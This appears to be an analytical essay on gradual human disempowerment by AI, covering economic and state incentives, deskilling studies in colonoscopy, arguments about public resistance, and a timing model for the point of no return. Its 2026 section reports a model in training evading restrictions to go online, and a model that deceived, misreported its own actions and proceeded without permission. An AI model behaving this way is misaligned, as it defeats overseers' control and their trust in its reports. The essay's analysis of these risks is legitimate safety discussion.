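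The pressure is weaker when oversight is a small part of the price. On a yearly premium of $1,200, the extra $17 is 1.4%, and some customers would probably pay that to have a person decide their claim. Oversight is a much greater disadvantage where speed matters, as in financial trading or air defence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies can influence both the governments that regulate them and the voters who choose those governments, so the state may not step in where markets fail. Companies that profit from replacing workers have more money for lobbying and advertising. They use it to win friendlier laws and public attitudes, which let them replace more workers. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public opinion of smoking.

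Tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight, and many governments now tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors. But it took decades, and smokers' deaths kept adding evidence of harm throughout. If AI companies resisted regulation while people were getting richer and healthier, their opponents would have no such evidence. Smoking also didn't weaken legislatures' ability to legislate, whereas a parliament that depends on AI advice might need that advice to regulate AI.

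States might also have less reason to listen to their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* points to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they need little tax from them. Suppose a government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, all of which a general strike would threaten. If taxes on AI profits later replaced most of this and the share from wages fell to 5%, the same strike would threaten only that 5%. AI could also help the police predict protests and break them up early, and AI systems, unlike human soldiers and officers, might never refuse an order to do so.

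Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

Some remedies could shift the problem from one part of society to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a monthly income, people depend less on employers but more on the state. A government that used to need its citizens' taxes can now threaten to stop their payments. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same problem in culture. A state that regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation gains power over what they read and say. Giving voters more direct power over the state would guard against this, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI systems that shape what voters want.

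These are reasons to choose remedies carefully, but they don't show that every remedy will backfire. For example, a government would find it harder to take away shares in AI companies that people owned outright than to stop paying them a monthly grant. Even so, *Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process it describes.

### Whether people could still do the work

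A government might overcome all this opposition and then find that too few people can do the work it wants to take back. Skills can start to disappear before AI replaces anyone. If students expect AI to read X-rays in ten years, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will spend less on teaching them. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

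People who keep their jobs may also get worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The tool turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

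The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had been working for almost 28 years.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma |
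|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. It fell at all four centres, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

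A hospital that started keeping records only after the AI tool arrived would have missed the decline. It would have seen doctors find adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without, and concluded that AI was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit AI has shown in randomised trials may come from doctors having become worse at working without it.

But the study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), thought the heavier workload might explain the result. The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are rarer in younger people. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,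 adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how much they find. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

The rate with the tool on was also lower than before the tool arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. If AI had only made doctors worse at working without it, the rate should not have fallen when they used it, so something else may have changed at the centres.

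A more direct test found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

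| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had learned from the tool or lost skill by using it.

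However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Unlike the Polish doctors, who kept switching between working with and without AI, the Norwegian doctors went back to working entirely without it, which may have helped them readjust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

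So there is little evidence that experienced professionals lose their skills within months. The greater danger is probably that a new generation never acquires them. Neither study could test that, because all the doctors had learned to do colonoscopies without AI.

A small reserve of skilled people could make a correction much faster. Suppose a bank needs 200 loan officers to take lending decisions back from AI. If each officer can train two newcomers a year, and newcomers can train others from their second year, the number of officers triples annually. A bank that kept 10 officers would have 270 after three years, while one that kept 25 would have 225 after two. A bank that kept none would have to hire from competitors, which would be impossible if they had kept none either.

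### Whether people would resist

One objection to these worries is that they treat people as too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises this objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and to a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas disruptive change in real societies also provokes opposition that can slow, redirect or stop it.

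Jedlička gives examples of resistance to automation. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that AI companies train on. Jedlička thinks that resistance to AI could be better organised than resistance to looms, because many of the workers under threat are highly skilled professionals.

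People also don't need proof before they act. Even a sound bank fails if its customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička argues that whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. If people act on blame alone, the attribution lag could shrink from years to weeks. The public might be wrong, but even if a country restricted AI because it blamed AI for a slump caused by high interest rates, the restriction would still slow delegation.

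People might respond before anything has gone wrong. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social development caused by people's expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Their hopes and fears become strong enough to change how companies and governments develop and use AI. A prediction that people will lose control could then help prevent that loss. This is a good answer to the case of the country whose welfare never falls, because its citizens could respond to the prospect of losing control before they became poorer.

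Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over how companies use AI. If one country lost control, others might still have it and learn from its loss. He suggests that Europe's social protections could soften job losses and prevent some conflict. But by his reasoning, those protections would also give people less cause to mobilise.

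*Gradual Disempowerment* considers whether people would notice and resist, but argues that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken resistance, and that AI-assisted security forces could make protest ineffective. Jedlička thinks the paper gives this conflict too little attention. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong the opposition would be, which neither side can measure.

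Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a government that crushes a revolt may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also grants that early choices about technology can become very hard to reverse, that people whose jobs depend on AI companies might form a powerful group that defends those companies, and that some people may become attached to AI companions and oppose restrictions on them. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he warns that this does not guarantee they would do so when facing AI systems smarter than people.

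Resistance probably works best while employers and governments still need people. The screenwriters' strike hurt studios because studios needed scripts. If AI could write everything a studio wanted, a strike would not hurt the studio. So Jedlička's argument is strongest early on, when national income may still be rising but some groups have already lost work. Those groups could mobilise long before average living standards fell, and they would have more power to force a change then than later.

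### Whether AI could repair the damage

Carl Shulman thought that a slow decline would be unstable because people could use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and repair the damage, which is also a reason to think correction could come. In the discussion beneath *What failure looks like*, he gave the example of social media feeds that manipulate users to get more clicks.

Shulman expects people either to manage this or to lose nearly all control, but he can also imagine a mixed outcome where AI takes over some countries before the rest solve the alignment problem. For example, AI might rule the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stay under human control. Rohin Shah, another commenter, was also fairly optimistic. He somewhat expected people to solve the slow version of the problem by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning.

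The commenter SoerenMind replied that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, just as it might with any other task. Shulman's plan is most plausible if people can check the system's solutions, but then supervising AI would be relatively easy to begin with, and Christiano's scenario would be less worrying. SoerenMind also saw a more hopeful possibility, in which people use a system that is somewhat smarter than them and somewhat aligned to help build the next one, and repeat the process. That requires alignment to keep up with intelligence at every step, which SoerenMind called a big assumption.

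Correction is also difficult when an AI system's owners profit from the harm. In Shulman's example, a social media company maximises clicks because clicks make money. An AI system perfectly aligned with the company's owners would keep maximising clicks, and probably do it better. Better alignment helps when a system fails to do what its owners want, but reversing harm that they profit from requires somebody else who wants the change and has the authority to impose it.

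Christiano conceded that the slow stage might last only about a year. He concentrated on it because he thought it contained the last moments when people could still avoid disaster. He wrote that if humans or AI had, by 2050, built a structure around the sun to capture its energy, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

A one-year stage would be too short to train loan officers or pass most laws. Only corrections that people had already prepared could help, such as a tested procedure for switching systems off or reserve staff who could take over the next morning.

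In a later clarification, which another commenter quoted, Christiano said that such a decline would become permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power. If he is right, people might recover even from a very low share of influence, provided the AI systems did not try to keep control. They would still have to relearn the work and rebuild their institutions.

### What companies corrected in 2026

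AI companies can detect a problem in a single system, trace it and begin correcting it within hours. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around restrictions that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

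A week later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer giving up a release for safety reasons, even though the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks alone.

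These cases support the view that people drop AI that serves them badly. OpenAI's own tests gave the warning before customers became worse off. There are also signs of the resistance Jedlička expects. OpenAI had paused some other work in August, after several senior safety staff left. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused.

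Competition continued throughout. Reuters journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A week later, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping.

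OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that access was at first limited to businesses, so that they could fix their own security weaknesses, and that OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company turned to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

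A four-week delay can be enough to repair a model, so the short pauses don't prove that the corrections were inadequate. But Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. Such a call makes sense if each company would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone, but it does not bind any of them.

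None of these corrections returned decisions from AI to people. A firm that had planned to let GPT-6.1 Astra run its purchasing could use GPT-6 Astra instead and delegate just as much. Fixing individual systems may speed up delegation, because customers hand more work to AI they trust. State laws that make developers publish safety plans or report serious incidents can expose a dangerous system sooner, but they don't require a bank, for example, to keep employees who can evaluate loans.

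People do sometimes take back work they have delegated to AI, on a small scale. Zhou reports that her endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI tool for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used the tool and 41.8% when they didn't, a difference small enough to be chance, and the unit stopped using it. This was easy because the doctors had worked without AI only three months earlier. After twenty years of using AI, a hospital might have no doctors left who had ever worked without it.

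### How the timing could work out

Suppose output grows by 10% a year and, as before, human consumption equals output multiplied by the human share. The share starts at 60% and shrinks by 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, because each delegation makes the next one easier. Suppose also that people pass the point of no return when their share drops below 25%.

| Year | Human share of output | Human consumption, compared with the start |
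|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – |
| 4 | 49.9% | 22% higher |
| 7 | 38.8% | 26% higher |
| 8 | 35.0% | 25% higher |
| 11 | 23.8% | 13% higher |
| 14 | 14.6% | 7% lower |

Consumption first falls in year 8, by 1%. The share drops below 25% in year 11, when people still consume about 13% more than at the start. They therefore have about three years to detect the decline, trace it to AI and correct it. Waiting until people are poorer than they were at the start would delay correction until year 14, three years too late.

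Three years would probably not be enough. Researchers took 33 months to report a gap in employment for young American workers and were still arguing about its cause 15 months later. With the same lags, people would still be arguing in year 12. The first decline would also be easy to dismiss, since consumption can fall by 1% in an ordinary recession.

An alarm set to go off when the human share drops below 50% would sound in year 4, about seven years before control is lost. If people spent four of those years working out what was happening, they would have three left, just enough for the bank with 10 trained officers to rebuild its staff. But in year 4 a government would have to ask people to accept higher costs while they were 22% richer than at the start and their consumption was still growing by more than 3% a year. Someone would also have to measure the human share, and labor share is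 only a rough substitute.

The result depends heavily on growth. Here the share shrinks exactly as before, so it still passes 25% in year 11.

| Output growth per year | Consumption first falls | Time left before the point of no return | Consumption in year 11, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 3 | 8 years | 32% lower |
| 10% | Year 8 | 3 years | 13% higher |
| 15% | Year 12 | None | 85% higher |

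Falling consumption gives a warning a year before the 50% alarm when growth is 5%. With 15% growth, the warning comes a year after the point of no return, so only the alarm is useful.

The 25% threshold is arbitrary. If the point of no return were at 40%, people would reach it in year 7, before their consumption had fallen. If it were at 15%, they would reach it in year 14 and have six years to respond. The actual point of no return may not correspond to any particular share of output, since it depends on whether enough people can still do the work and whether AI systems would let them. Moon and Boudreaux's end state, in which a single group decides everything, is a less arbitrary marker but just as hard to locate in advance.

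A partial correction would give governments more time but could also hide the problem. Suppose governments act as soon as consumption falls in year 8 and, from year 9, hold the yearly decline in the human share to 5%. The share then falls below 25% in year 15 instead of year 11. But consumption starts growing again immediately, by 4.5% a year. A government that judged its policy by living standards would think it had solved the problem, and it might do nothing more while the human share continued to shrink.
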